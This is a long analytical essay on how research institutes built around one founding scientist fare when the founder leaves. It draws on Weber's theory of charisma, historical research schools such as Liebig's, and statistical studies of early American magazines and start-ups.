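# Founder dependence and succession in research institutes built around one scientist

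## What it means for an institute to depend on its founder

Some research institutes grow up around one scientist, who chooses the questions, raises the money and attracts the staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded one, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford University in 2005, and was still in charge when it closed in April 2024. The Rockefeller Institute in New York took shape under its first director, the pathologist Simon Flexner, and has continued for decades since his death. *Research Organizations and Major Discoveries* (Hollingsworth, 2002) traces it through seven later heads.

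Founder dependence is the degree to which an institute's direction, money, staff, reputation and control rest on its founder. Succession is the passing of the founder's roles to other people, whether by plan, under pressure or because the founder dies. A first director like Flexner counts as a founder for this purpose, although John D. Rockefeller's funding relieved him of one large burden. Bostrom had not left when his Oxford institute closed, so the closure was not a failed succession. Some kinds of founder dependence can cause an institute to fail while the founder still works there.

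### Five things that can rest on a founder

Historians of science use the term "research school" for a group of scientists trained by one leader who share that leader's methods and problems. According to Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, such a school depends on patrons, a steady supply of students, problems that people can solve in limited time by predictable methods, reliable ways of reaching readers, and a leader who can point the work in a productive direction. In a founder-led institute, one person may provide nearly all of this. An institute also has a board or a budget that somebody formally controls, which a professor's circle of students usually lacks, so it can depend on its founder in five ways.

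An institute depends on its founder for research direction when nobody else decides what to work on. In an extreme case from publishing, Charles Brockden Brown wrote almost everything original in his *Literary Magazine and American Register*, which ran from 1803 to 1807, according to *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire's (2004) study of founders and early American magazines.

An institute depends on its founder for money when donors give to the person more than to the organization. After a leadership dispute in the 1980s at the Pacific Research Institute, a Californian think tank, the displaced side set up the Independent Institute in Oakland and, according to Forbes, took some of the supporters with it.

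An institute's recruitment depends on its founder when people join to work with that person. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé described his training by naming his teachers, without mentioning their universities. He said he had begun as a pupil of Justus Liebig and become a pupil of Dumas, Gerhardt and Williamson.

Standing with outsiders is the trust that funders, officials and other scientists place in an institute because of who leads it. Jari Tuomala, Donald Yeh and Katie Smith Milway write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when Dan Cardinali took over the American charity Communities In Schools, he used the "moral authority" of its founder, Bill Milliken, to win acceptance for a new strategy. But standing is not enough to keep an organization going, since Benjamin Franklin had plenty of it in 1741 and his *General Magazine* still folded after six issues.

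Formal control means votes on the board, the power to hire and dismiss, or a signature on the budget. Wendy Kopp stepped down as leader of Teach For America, the teaching charity she founded, and became chair of its board, which in effect made her the boss of her successors. She later said she should not have taken the post. Critics who speak of "founder's syndrome" mostly mean this fifth kind. Kellogg College's *Founder Leadership Research Project* defines the syndrome as founders keeping so much control that they create problems, up to the failure of the organization.

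An institute can stop depending on its founder in some of the five ways before others. Many founders step back by giving up some roles and keeping others, such as a board seat or an advisory title. At the Drucker Institute, which applies the ideas of the management writer Peter Drucker, the founding executive director Rick Wartzman handed over to his deputy, Zach First, in February 2016. First took charge of the staff at once but took over fundraising gradually, while Wartzman kept talking to donors and brought him into the conversations. Wartzman stayed on as a paid adviser to finish two projects, and a year later became director of a new centre that had grown out of one of them. February 2016 is therefore the right date for the change in who led the staff, but too early for the change in fundraising. Any announcement that a founder has "stepped down" may likewise be accurate for only some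 of the founder's roles.

### Four outcomes and three meanings of survival

Once the founder has gone, an institute may continue on roughly its old course, or it may keep its name and staff but take up different questions. A university or another body may absorb it, ending its independence, or it may close.

Real cases blur these lines, so anyone who counts them has to decide how to classify them. Haveman and Khaire treated a magazine as dead only when it stopped publishing for good. They did not count mergers, or suspensions of some months, because magazines often paused in hard times and came back. In some mergers a thriving organization absorbs a failing one, while in others two healthy organizations join to become larger, and a bare record of the merger may not show which happened. An institute that moves into a university after its founder dies raises the same doubt. A split such as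 the one at the Pacific Research Institute is hard to classify for a different reason, since the old organization continues but loses part of what sustained it.

The evidence is mixed on whether organizations change direction after a founder leaves. Haveman and Khaire cite older studies in which organizations often changed strategy, partly because successors tended to come from outside. Among start-ups, however, Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim found that firms that lost a founder were about 50% less likely to change, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What happens to a business when the founder leaves*. Rice Business' *Founder turnover can leave startups stranded* explains that change here meant moving to another industry or place. These findings use different measures and different kinds of organizations, and a research institute closely resembles neither kind. Still, the start-up result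 suggests caution in interpreting continuity, since an institute may keep to its founder's course because the course is good or because nobody who remains has the authority to change it.

"Survival" is even more ambiguous, because it can refer to three separate things. The organization can continue as a legal body with staff and a budget, the mission can continue inside the organization or elsewhere, and the research can stay as good as it was.

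An institute's mission can outlast the institute. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute no longer exists, but its farewell page lists AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and university centres that now pursue topics it once studied almost alone. This is the institute's own flattering account of its legacy, though the spread of the topics is easy enough to confirm. An organization can also keep its building and endowment but lose interest in what its founder cared about.

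Quality is the hardest of the three to establish. Hollingsworth judges the Rockefeller Institute by its major discoveries, and an appendix lists the scientists who made all or part of one there, with the recognition that followed. As "all or part" suggests, a discovery can rarely be credited to a single institution. Recognition is also slow, so prizes awarded in the ten years after a founder leaves may reward work done under the founder, and a decline could stay hidden for a long time. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a different test, whether a research programme still generates novel predictions and theories, but Servos warns that judging a programme's fruitfulness is "a tricky business" and that verdicts on research schools often depend on it.

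Loyalty to the mission may even damage the research. Francis Japp, a chemist, thought that if Kekulé had accepted an assistantship under Liebig, he might have spent his life producing "research work cut to a single pattern". Kekulé told people to free themselves from the spirit of the school. Servos thinks the danger is overstated, because too many eminent scientists have come from the laboratories of other eminent scientists for such training to be dulling. But he is writing about pupils of a living master, and Japp's worry applies more strongly to an institute that keeps following a dead founder's plan.

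Trouble with leadership is different from any of these losses. Bigelow reported in *Salk Institute, Unable To Retain A President, Struggles* that by 1995 the Salk Institute in San Diego had failed for seven years to recruit and keep a leader. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, gave up the presidency after ten months. The institute nonetheless kept its reputation as a leading centre for biomedical research.

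### Who appoints the successor

An institute's legal status determines who chooses its next leader and who can decide not to appoint one.

The board of an independent nonprofit formally controls who succeeds the founder, but the founder has often picked the board members, or at least charmed them. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article found that boards of founder-led organizations commonly skipped performance reviews of the founder, oversaw programmes and finances weakly, and lacked independence. An insider at one education charity recalled that board meetings let the founder "hold court", and the board did not know about operational problems that the successor then had to fix. Funding may also be insecure. The Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome* observes that many charities rely heavily on the founder's skill at fundraising, and that some founders avoid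 or even sabotage planning for a future without them.

A university unit has a host institution, the larger body that legally contains it and employs its staff, and the host's officers appoint the unit's head. Under the UC Regents' *Regents Policy 2307* (1993), the chancellor of each University of California campus appoints the directors of its research units. The university's president approves the creation and closure of units after taking advice from the chancellors and the Academic Senate, and no unit may continue without periodic review. At the University of Copenhagen, under the *UCPH statutes*, the dean of a faculty appoints and dismisses heads of department.

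UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures* allow the proposal for a new unit to name its founding director, so the university can approve the founder and the idea together. The chancellor or the vice chancellor for research chooses later directors, and the unit's advisory committee may suggest candidates. Under the Regents' policy, a director must normally be a tenured professor, but the units have no budgeted faculty positions of their own and confer no professorial titles. A founder's deputy who holds only a research contract is therefore ineligible unless the president makes an exception. After fifteen years, a unit must also justify its continued existence at every review, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Review Process*.

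Germany's Max Planck Society, which runs dozens of institutes largely on public money, uses a third arrangement. Its central supervisory body, the Senate, appoints institute directors and decides which institutes to open or close. The society says the Senate includes five ministers or under-secretaries from the federal and state governments, along with scientists and people from business and the media. Commissions that include outside specialists prepare the Senate's decisions, and boards of scientists, more than three-quarters of them from institutions abroad, evaluate each institute's work. Directors become emeriti at a statutory retirement age, according to the society's *Scientific Members and Emeriti*, so their departures are seldom a surprise.

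A university or scientific society oversees many units, so when a founder leaves, it can consider whether the post, rooms and money would do more good elsewhere. A university unit or a Max Planck institute may therefore close after its founder leaves, even if it is doing well and has a willing successor. An independent nonprofit does not face this kind of reallocation because its board has only one organization to look after. But if its donors leave with the founder, it has no host institution to pay the salaries.

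### Why the record misleads

Founders do not leave at random, so simply comparing organizations that lost their founders with organizations that did not gives a misleading measure of what founders are worth. Statisticians call this problem selection.

A founder's departure can seem to raise the risk of closure even when it has no effect, because founders may be more likely to leave institutes that are already in trouble. Suppose that half of troubled institutes and a tenth of healthy ones close within five years, whether or not the founder stays. Suppose also that 20 of 100 institutes are in trouble and 80 are healthy, and that founders leave ten of each. Six of the 20 institutes whose founders left will close (30%), compared with 12 of the 80 whose founders stayed (15%).

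Tuomala and his co-authors learned from interviews that boards often waited until the situation was critical before removing a founder. Haveman and Khaire describe an older hypothesis of a vicious circle, in which poor performance leads to a succession, which disrupts the work and makes performance worse. If so, the founder's departure does harm, but a simple comparison exaggerates it because performance was already poor.

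Founders also leave because things are going well. Noam Wasserman followed 202 internet companies in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) and found that founders became much more likely to be replaced as chief executive after they finished developing the product or raised a new round of investment. A company at that stage needs different skills, and its investors have gained influence. This creates the opposite bias, making departure look harmless or even healthy because it happens at strong firms. *Entrepreneurial transitions* (Boeker and Karichalil, 2002) found both patterns, with founders leaving more often when firms grew slowly or quickly than when growth was moderate. In a sample that mixes these firms, one therefore cannot tell in which direction selection has biased the result.

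Boeker and Karichalil also found that founders who worked in research and development were less likely to leave, as were those with a board seat or a large ownership stake. If that carries over to institutes, a scientist who both directs the research and sits on the board will tend to stay until forced out by illness, age or a crisis, and the departures available for study will be unrepresentative. Founders' motives for leaving also differ. A survey of 105 founders of social ventures, described by EIX, a publication on entrepreneurship, found that some founders' plans to leave depended on how the venture was doing, while others' hardly did. One way to avoid these problems is to study founders who died prematurely, since they did not choose when to leave. J. Daniel Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that such deaths help to isolate "the causal, not merely correlational, effects of founder loss".

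Survivorship bias is a separate problem and harder to correct. Institutes that lasted have archives, anniversaries and historians, while one that closed two years after its director retired may have left only a few annual reports. Servos adds that historians like conflict, and he wonders how much their instinct for a good story determines what they study. Historians will write about a bitter succession at a famous laboratory sooner than an uneventful one at a forgotten institute.

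Haveman and Khaire compiled a list of 4,053 American magazines from 81 histories, checklists and bibliographies, but they estimated that this was only about 40% of those published in the period. Short-lived and small-circulation titles were among the most likely to be missing, along with titles from the South, where many libraries burned during and after the Civil War. Gaps in the records then cut the sample to 2,593. These omissions must make magazines as a whole look longer-lived than they were, but it is less clear how they bias the estimated effect of losing a founder. Some of the missing magazines presumably folded soon after the founder left, and omitting them makes departure look safer than it was. But a magazine that folded after three issues had most likely never changed hands, and omitting magazines like that makes keeping a founder look safer too.

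## Theories of why founders are hard to replace

Because the records are so patchy, it helps to know beforehand what effects a founder's departure should have, and why. Many later writers start from the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), which distinguishes three reasons people obey authority. People obey legal authority because rules entitle the holder of an office to give certain orders. They obey traditional authority because custom has long put such a person in charge, and charismatic authority because they trust one individual's exceptional gifts.

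### Authority that rests on one person

Weber used "charisma" as a neutral term for a quality that depends only on how followers regard the leader, so a fraud could have it as well as a prophet or a war hero. Followers also need evidence of it, and a leader who goes too long without success, above all one who no longer benefits them, will probably lose their obedience. For a scientist, the evidence would be new results, prizes and grants.

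In Weber's description, such a leader's staff have no defined posts, salaries or prospects of promotion. The leader calls them to the work, steps in when they fall short, and decides each dispute afresh because there are no general rules. The group relies on gifts, sometimes large ones involving foundations, and looks down on the pursuit of a regular income. Real cases only approach this pure type, and research institutes do pay salaries. But an institute comes fairly close if its founder hires people after a conversation, picks projects one at a time and funds the work with one donation after another.

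Charismatic authority cannot last in its pure form. Followers want the community to continue, and the staff want this most because they want to support families and have a secure place in society. They turn authority that rests on a person into offices, rules and traditions, a change Max Weber called routinization. The pressure for it usually becomes obvious once the leader has gone and somebody has to take over.

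### Six ways to find a successor

He listed six ways of replacing a leader, mostly with examples from religion and monarchy, and each has a rough counterpart in a research institute.

A leader can name a successor, as Roman magistrates did, and the followers then have to recognize the choice. In an institute, the successor is a deputy whom the founder picks and presents to staff and donors. The deputy's claim to lead depends on the founder's endorsement, so it may weaken if the staff decide the founder chose badly, or if the founder stays nearby and seems to have second thoughts.

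A leader's closest followers can choose the successor, as clergy once chose bishops. Max Weber insisted that this was not originally an election. The followers had a duty to find the person who truly had the gift, a minority might be right against the majority, and a wrong choice called for atonement. Senior scientists who worked beside a founder may feel a similar duty when they choose one of their own. Later, people care less about whether the choice was right and more about whether the choosers followed the correct procedure.

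Followers may also believe that a leader's gift runs in the family, in which case the heir leads by right of birth and may have no exceptional quality. Scientific posts seldom pass this way, but Morrell (1972) records an attempt in *The Chemist Breeders*. In 1846 Thomas Thomson, professor of chemistry at Glasgow, asked the Lord Advocate of Scotland to let him resign in favour of his nephew and favourite pupil, but the Lord Advocate refused.

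When a board lists the founder's qualities and looks for someone who has them, its search resembles the one for a new Dalai Lama, in which people look for a child with signs that mark him as a reincarnation. The successor's legitimacy then comes from meeting the criteria, and therefore from rules, even if the board believes it is looking for another genius.

A leader chosen by oracle or by lot gains authority because people trust the method, much as scientists may accept a new director because they trust the outside experts who recommended that person. Anointing and coronation transfer charisma from a person to an office, and Max Weber called the result the charisma of office. A professor who takes up an old and famous chair has some of this authority from the first day, but an institute that has had only one director has no such office to offer a successor.

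Max Weber argued that when a charismatic leader is succeeded, people come to obey something other than one person's abilities, such as a list of criteria, a procedure, the founder's word or an office. This makes the next director easier to replace, but also less powerful. Followers gradually introduce training and tests for new recruits, which a charismatic leader can resist but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. A founder might hire a brilliant outsider with no degree, while the successor would have to persuade a committee. Donations also cannot pay for permanent routine administration, so the successor has to find a steady income that the founder may never have needed.

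Unlike disciples, however, scientists have their own reputations and can take other jobs, and outside colleagues judge their work whoever directs them. The theory is also easy to fit to any result afterwards, since one can always call a smooth succession well routinized and a failed one badly routinized. A fair test would require checking, before the founder leaves, whether the institute has regular income, defined posts and rules for hiring.

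### What an organization keeps from its founding

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe (1986), in *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, explained why the change Weber considered necessary often does not happen. He argued that people can invent a form of organization only if their society already supplies the means for it. Once a form becomes possible, people whose purposes it suits tend to found organizations of that type, and the basic structure then stays fairly stable.

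His example is urban construction, with its specialized craftsmen, separate subcontractors and unions for each craft, and contracts between builder and customer. This arrangement developed in European cities before the industrial revolution. It needed fairly dense settlement, enforceable contracts, guilds that trained workers outside the family, and labourers who could move between employers. It has persisted partly because it suits the problems of building and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

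Stinchcombe wrote about types of organization, so applying his idea to one institute and its founder takes an extra step. Haveman and Khaire cite some work that does this. Trice and Beyer compared Alcoholics Anonymous with the National Council on Alcoholism and found that differences between the founders' beliefs matched differences in the organizations' routines and structures. The founders of Israeli kibbutzim held socialist Zionist beliefs that required self-sufficiency, and the communities banned hired labour for many years.

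An institute may keep features from its founder's time, such as a director who decides everything, a shortage of middle managers or a budget built around one donor. The founder's job description also remains, and the board may look for one person to fill it when it would do better to divide the work between two. The institute's structure, like its course, may persist because it still works or only because vested interests protect it.

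### Does a change of leader matter at all?

Neither theory settles whether an organization will do better or worse under a new leader. Scholars have given three incompatible answers, which Haveman and Khaire review.

Alvin Gouldner and Oscar Grusky expected a change of leader to harm an organization, because a new leader upsets working routines, interrupts the chain of command and makes employees feel insecure. Losing a founder should be worse than losing an ordinary manager, because founders care more about the organization and often own much of it, and so work harder for it. Founder-run organizations also tend to be young, and a founder's departure forces people to redefine senior jobs and reporting lines. The ownership argument does not apply to nonprofits, which have no owners, but the other arguments apply to a small institute at least as well as to a firm.

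In 1962, Robert Guest described a change of management that reduced conflict without causing chaos. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained such improvements by arguing that succession gives an organization a more up-to-date picture of its surroundings, which helps it plan. Other researchers found that growth and financial returns rose after a change of executives, especially when the newcomers were outsiders. Just as a growing company may come to need skills that its founder lacks, a scientist who founded an institute when its field was small may be a poor judge of how the field has changed since. An outsider might know the newer methods, but this helps only if the staff and donors stay.

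William Gamson and Norman Scotch disputed both views in 1964. They reanalysed Grusky's data on baseball teams and found no visible rise or fall in performance after a team changed its manager. Two later studies found no difference in financial performance between firms run by their founders and firms run by others. Scholars who accept such results argue that leaders control less than people suppose, because the organization's structure and outside forces limit what any leader can do, and that what leaders do is largely symbolic.

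Baseball is a favourable setting for the no-difference view because a manager works within fixed rules and a fixed schedule, whereas the founder of a research institute largely decides which problems it works on. The view is therefore most plausible for institutes in established fields, where scientists elsewhere agree on the important problems and a public funder pays for work on them.

### What a scientific leader can hand on

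General theories of organization leave out much that is specific to science. Morrell compared Thomson's laboratory at Glasgow with the one that Justus Liebig opened at the University of Giessen in 1824, and first listed what an ideal research school of the period would have needed. Much of this matches Servos's list of patrons, students, methods and outlets for publication. Morrell adds that the research programme should be too large for one person and that the director's reputation should match his ambitions. The techniques should be simple, fast and reliable enough for average students to publish competent work, preferably in a new field. Ideally, the director should control a journal.

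Liebig had the right technique, which was to find the composition of organic compounds by burning them in an apparatus he had perfected. Before that, only a few of the best chemists could get accurate results, but with his apparatus ordinary students could too. From 1839 he also charged only 78 florins (£6 14s) for a course that ran six days a week for eight or nine months.

Thomson also charged little, about £1 a month, but he set his students to work on atomic weights and the composition of minerals. Mineral analysis was already a well-developed field with strong competitors. In 1825 he published a book summarizing ten years of results, and two years later Berzelius, Europe's leading inorganic analyst, accused him of making up many of its fundamental experiments. Thomson denied it, but the attack badly damaged his reputation. By the mid-1830s he was sending his better pupils to Giessen,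 and his eventual successor at Glasgow, Thomas Anderson, was a pupil of Liebig.

Liebig found posts for many of his students. When the new College of Chemistry in London needed a professor in 1845, he suggested three of his former assistants and even accepted the terms on behalf of one of them, Hofmann, who then ran the school largely as Liebig ran his laboratory at Giessen. A leader's methods can thus continue at other institutions, whatever happens to the original laboratory.

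This general model is based on only two schools and gives most weight to research pupils. Only about a fifth of Liebig's students worked on organic chemistry problems he had set, and many others spread his ideas through industry and government. Carneiro (1992), in *The Research School of Chemistry of Adolphe Wurtz*, warns that historians are tempted to make each case fit such models and leave out whatever was peculiar to it. She also quotes a definition by the historian Gerald Geison that emphasises daily contact. He defines a research school as mature scientists who pursue a reasonably coherent programme beside advanced students in the same institution, with "direct, continuous social and intellectual interaction".

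A director can easily hand on several of these ingredients. An apparatus works for anyone who learns to use it, and someone new can take over a laboratory, a journal or a professorship. But these lose value over time, so somebody has to decide when to move on and what to do next. Thomson's group analysed hundreds of minerals and described about fifty new species, yet the results attracted little notice because the field no longer opened new lines of research.

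Judgement about what to study is harder to pass on than apparatus. Liebig chose organic chemistry when the more active chemistry professors in Germany were working on inorganic problems, and a successor could not have learned from his apparatus when to make another such choice. But judgement can be partly learned from others. Liebig had learned what Morrell calls "the less tangible arts of scientific research" by working in Gay-Lussac's laboratory in Paris. If scientists learn judgement by working beside someone who has it, a founder has to pass it on before leaving.

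A founder's reputation is the hardest asset to pass on. Liebig's recommendation gave Hofmann some benefit from Liebig's reputation, but Hofmann still had to earn his own. Thomson's support was not enough to get his nephew the chair.

### Predictions for an institute with a mission and one famous scientist

Haveman and Khaire expect founders with a cause to be especially hard to replace. They borrow another distinction from Weber, between organizations that exist to serve a belief and those that are tools for some further end, such as profit. If an organization exists because of its founder's zeal, they argue, the founder's departure removes what sustained it, and an equally zealous successor will be hard to find. A less zealous founder is easier to replace, and the organization may even gain from the change. They tested this on their American magazines.

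A strong mission could also make a founder easier to replace, if others at the institute share the founder's conviction. Staff who joined for the cause rather than for the founder can stay loyal to it after the founder leaves, and the board can choose a successor from among them.

| Theory | What should happen when the scientist leaves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weber: routinization | Institutes that live on personal gifts and have few rules struggle most. Those that survive become more formal, and their directors less powerful. | Informal institutes pass smoothly to a new leader and stay informal. |
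| Stinchcombe: persistence of founding forms | The original structure remains, including a director's job made for one person. | Successors soon redesign the institute. |
| Gouldner and Grusky: disruption | Work suffers and closure becomes more likely soon after the departure. | Unplanned departures do no damage. |
| Guest, Pfeffer and Salancik: renewal | The institute takes up newer questions and does better work, especially under an outsider. | Outsiders bring no improvement. |
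| Gamson and Scotch: no difference | Results depend on money and the state of the field, whoever leads. | Institutes that lose a leader by chance fare differently from similar ones that do not. |
| Morrell: research schools | Methods and posts survive, but the choice of problems and the supply of recruits get worse unless the successor has an independent reputation. | Recruitment and quality hold up under a little-known successor. |
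| Haveman and Khaire: zeal | The stronger the founder's cause, the greater the risk of closure. | Institutes with a strong mission last as well as others. |

The predictions drawn from Weber, Stinchcombe and Morrell extend their arguments to a case that none of them discussed. An institute's closure alone is weak evidence for choosing between the theories, because several of them predict it. The timing of the damage is more useful, because damage from disruption should appear quickly and then fade, while damage from losing the founder's judgement might not appear for years, until the staff have used up the founder's last ideas.

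## Statistical studies of organizations whose founders left

Early American magazines are useful for testing some of these predictions because one founder might choose a magazine's contents while another managed its money, and historians often recorded who did which. Haveman and Khaire followed 2,593 magazines founded between 1741 and 1860 until each one closed or the period ended. Their data contain one record per magazine per year, 16,640 in all, and include 2,040 closures. Founding editors left 256 times and founding publishers 241 times.

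A magazine's editor solicited articles and set the tone, while its publisher managed the finances and oversaw the printing. The editor is most like an institute's scientific director, who sets the direction of research, and the publisher is more like an executive director, who runs staff, money and operations. Haveman and Khaire expected a magazine to suffer more from losing its founding editor than its founding publisher, because editors had more power to put their own beliefs into print.

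Founders' departures can explain only a minority of the 2,040 closures, since even if all 497 departures had ended in closure, they would account for fewer than a quarter of the total. Most of the magazines that closed did so while their founders were still in charge or just as their founders left.

### Scoring a magazine's ideology

To find out how strongly different kinds of magazine stood for a cause, Haveman and Khaire counted how often any of 44 words appeared in 120 prospectuses, the statements in which new magazines set out their aims. The prospectuses came from a digital library. They built the word list by looking up "ideology" and "zeal" in a thesaurus, following the synonyms of the synonyms, and adding "abolition" and related words to suit the period. The list includes "fervor", "devout" and "emancipation", but also "truth", "philosophy" and "instruct", which a chemist might use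 without promoting a cause.

They rated the third of prospectuses with the fewest such words as low in ideology and the third with the most as high. Then they gave every magazine of a given type the same score. Religious and social reform magazines counted as strongly ideological, and political, women's and children's magazines as moderately so. Literary, general, agricultural, medical and scientific magazines counted as weakly ideological.

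The evidence for some of these labels is thin. Twenty of the 28 religious prospectuses scored high, but only six of the 12 from social reform magazines did, and five scored low. Only nine scientific magazines contributed a prospectus, of which four scored low, four medium and one high. Many other scientific magazines had no prospectus, which Haveman and Khaire took as a sign of little zeal. The score also depends on a magazine's subject rather than its particular founder, so a crusading founder of a scientific magazine gets the same score as one with little zeal.

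### What the departure of an editor did

The failure rate is the chance that an organization still alive at a given moment closes in the next short interval, and statisticians call it the hazard rate. Haveman and Khaire modelled it, in simplified form, as

r = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …)

where each x is a fact about the magazine in a given year and each b is a coefficient that they estimated from the data. The facts include the magazine's age, how often it appeared, whether it was published in a city, and whether a founder had left. The exponential keeps the rate above zero and makes the separate influences multiply. If a yes-or-no fact has coefficient b, the failure rate is e to the power b times as high when the answer is yes. The method also makes proper use of the 553 magazines that had not closed by 1860, since each adds to the count of years survived without adding a closure.

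The coefficient for a founding editor's departure was 0.553, which means that a magazine that had lost its founding editor had a failure rate about 74% higher than an otherwise similar magazine that had not (e^0.553 ≈ 1.74). An average of about 12% of magazines closed each year, so the departure would raise a typical magazine's yearly chance of closing to about 20%.

| Fact about the magazine | Coefficient | Failure rate multiplied by | 95% range |
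|---|---|---|---|
| Founding editor has left | 0.553 | 1.74 | 1.12 to 2.70 |
| Founding publisher has left | 0.349 | 1.42 | 0.96 to 2.10 |
| Published in a city | -0.251 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| Tied to a church, college or society | -0.455 | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.75 |

The ranges come from the standard errors that Haveman and Khaire report. Because the publisher's range includes 1, the effect of his departure was not statistically significant, and they concluded that losing the editor matters more. The data don't establish this, because the two ranges overlap almost entirely and the gap between the coefficients (0.204) is smaller than its standard error of about 0.3. The magazine data are fairly good evidence that an editor's departure was associated with closure, but weak evidence that it was worse than a publisher's.

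Many founders held both posts, as the founder of an institute often does. Haveman and Khaire wrote that losing such a founder was not especially painful, but the coefficient they cited (0.094) measures the effect of having one person in both posts. The coefficient for that person's departure was 0.565 and statistically significant. Their table therefore supports their original hypothesis, that a magazine is in more danger when one person's departure leaves both posts vacant. They also found that magazines with several publishers survived longer.

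They found that the editor's departure did more harm at magazines with a strong ideology, as their theory of zeal predicted, but that ideology made no such difference when the publisher left. However, their table labels the ideology score "1 = high" and "3 = low", while they interpret the coefficients as if a higher score meant more ideology. If the label is right, the result reverses, and the editor's departure did more harm at magazines with a weak ideology. The label is probably a slip, because the score rises with ties to churches, colleges and learned societies, and one would expect church magazines to be among the most ideological. But medical journals had such ties too, so this isn't conclusive. The direction of the effect is too uncertain for its size to be worth calculating.

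### Whether a sponsor helps

Magazines with ties to a church, a college, or a medical or literary society had a failure rate about 37% lower than that of other magazines. These sponsors are the closest equivalent in the data to a host institution. Haveman and Khaire expected them to be especially useful when a founder left, since a church could fund the magazine while it found a successor who shared the founder's beliefs.

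The evidence for this cushioning is weak. Across all magazines, sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect of losing the editor. It seemed to do so only in strongly ideological magazines, where the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (P below .06 rather than .05). A sponsor could still help by lowering the failure rate in general. Multiplying the 1.74 for losing an editor by the 0.63 for having a sponsor gives a sponsored magazine that had lost its editor a failure rate only about 10% above that of an unsponsored magazine that had kept its editor. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different versions of the model. Churches and colleges may also have preferred to sponsor magazines that already looked sound.

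### Did the departures cause the closures?

Founders do not leave at random, and the resulting selection bias can reverse the apparent effect of their departure. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx combined a database of venture capital investments with their own records of founders' departures. In a simple analysis, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse. Between 1995 and 2016, however, fourteen American states changed their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving to work for a competitor. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to how well any one start-up was doing. When Ewens and Marx looked at the differences in replacement that the changes produced, they found that replacing a founder improved performance.

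The method has a weakness, since a new law might also help a start-up by making ordinary engineers easier to hire. The finding concerns founders whom investors replaced with an outside executive, which is different from an editor retiring or dying.

Selection could also distort the magazine result. Haveman and Khaire lacked reliable circulation figures for many titles and used age as a proxy for size, so their model cannot account for editors who quit because their magazines were losing subscribers. Comparing editors with publishers provides a partial check. Publishers handled the money and would have noticed trouble at least as early, so if people were simply leaving failing magazines, publishers' departures should be linked to failure as strongly as editors' departures. The link is somewhat weaker for publishers, but the difference is too small to settle the matter.

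Dating errors are another problem. For 13% of magazines, Haveman and Khaire had no founding date or no closing date and filled it in with a random draw, which could add as much as five years for magazines founded from 1826 onward. They also measured departures at the start of each year and closures during it. A magazine that closed three months after its editor left could therefore count as having closed without a succession, which would make losing an editor look safer than it was.

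Findings from other organizations differ on the effect of a new leader. Haveman and Khaire cite Glenn Carroll's 1984 work on publisher succession at newspapers among the studies that found harm. Carroll's result is hard to reconcile with Haveman and Khaire's own finding for publishers, unless a newspaper's publisher ran the whole paper and not just the accounts and the printing. Gutiérrez, Nunez Nickel and Gomez-Mejía studied every Spanish newspaper from 1966 to 1993 and found that changes of executive helped newspapers survive. Falling performance often came before a change, and it raised the second-in-command's risk of being replaced much more than the top executive's. Presumably few of these executives were founders, so the Spanish evidence is more relevant to changing managers in an established industry than to losing the person who started the paper.

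Haveman (1993), in *Ghosts of Managers Past*, examined small organizations that changed their managers or presidents. Succession made closure more likely, especially in young organizations, and the effect faded with time. Gouldner and Grusky's theory of disruption predicts this timing. The study shows no sign of slow damage from lost judgement, but the departure of an ordinary manager is unlikely to cause any.

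### Why success gets founders replaced

Founders of companies that take outside investment tend to lose the top job early. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) reported on 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. After three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it first sold shares to the public. In a later talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) said that half of founders had been replaced after a little over four years, and 52% by the third round of investment. The board had started the process in 73% of cases.

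Wasserman's earlier study of internet companies, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, used the same kind of event-history model as the magazine study, but to predict when founders would be replaced rather than when firms would close. He pointed out that founders celebrate finishing a product or raising a new round of investment, though these milestones put their jobs at risk. A failing founder can at least see why the board wants a change, but one who has just delivered a product and impressed new investors is "the last person" open to hearing it, and loyal employees may take the founder's side.

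A new round of investment is a mark of success, but it also transfers power to the investors who join the board. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering* helps to separate the two. Companies that had completed more rounds of financing were less likely to have founders in executive posts, but companies with fast-growing sales were not. Sales growth is a mark of success that doesn't give investors more power, so the investors' power probably explains more of the pattern than success does. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* reviews earlier research that supports this explanation, in which founders backed by venture capital lost their posts at markedly higher rates than founders without powerful outside investors. Wasserman (2015), in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, called the founder's choice a "control dilemma", since a founder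 who attracts the resources to build a valuable company may have to give up control of it.

The founder of a nonprofit institute can often avoid that dilemma, because a large grant may double the staff but does not usually give the donor votes on the board. An institute can therefore outgrow its founder's skills, as a start-up does, and have nobody with both the power and the motive to replace the founder. This is less true of a university unit, because the university appoints its director. Founders who are scientists seem harder to replace even in business. Companies kept their founders as chief executives more often when the top team had more specialized technical knowledge, which fits Boeker and Karichalil's finding about founders in research and development.

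Wasserman (2003) found two other differences between first and later successions. Nearly all the first successors came from outside the firm, and many founders stayed on under them. His replacement figures therefore include many founders who gave up the top job but did not leave. This is also common in research, where a former director may keep a laboratory at the institute.

### What start-ups lose with a founder

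Start-ups change less after losing a founder, even though investors often replace founders to change the company's course. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, found this in American government records on 33,000 start-ups from 1990 to 2015. They first found the pattern among firms whose founders had left for any reason, and it held when they compared firms whose founders had died prematurely with nearly identical firms in the same region and industry.

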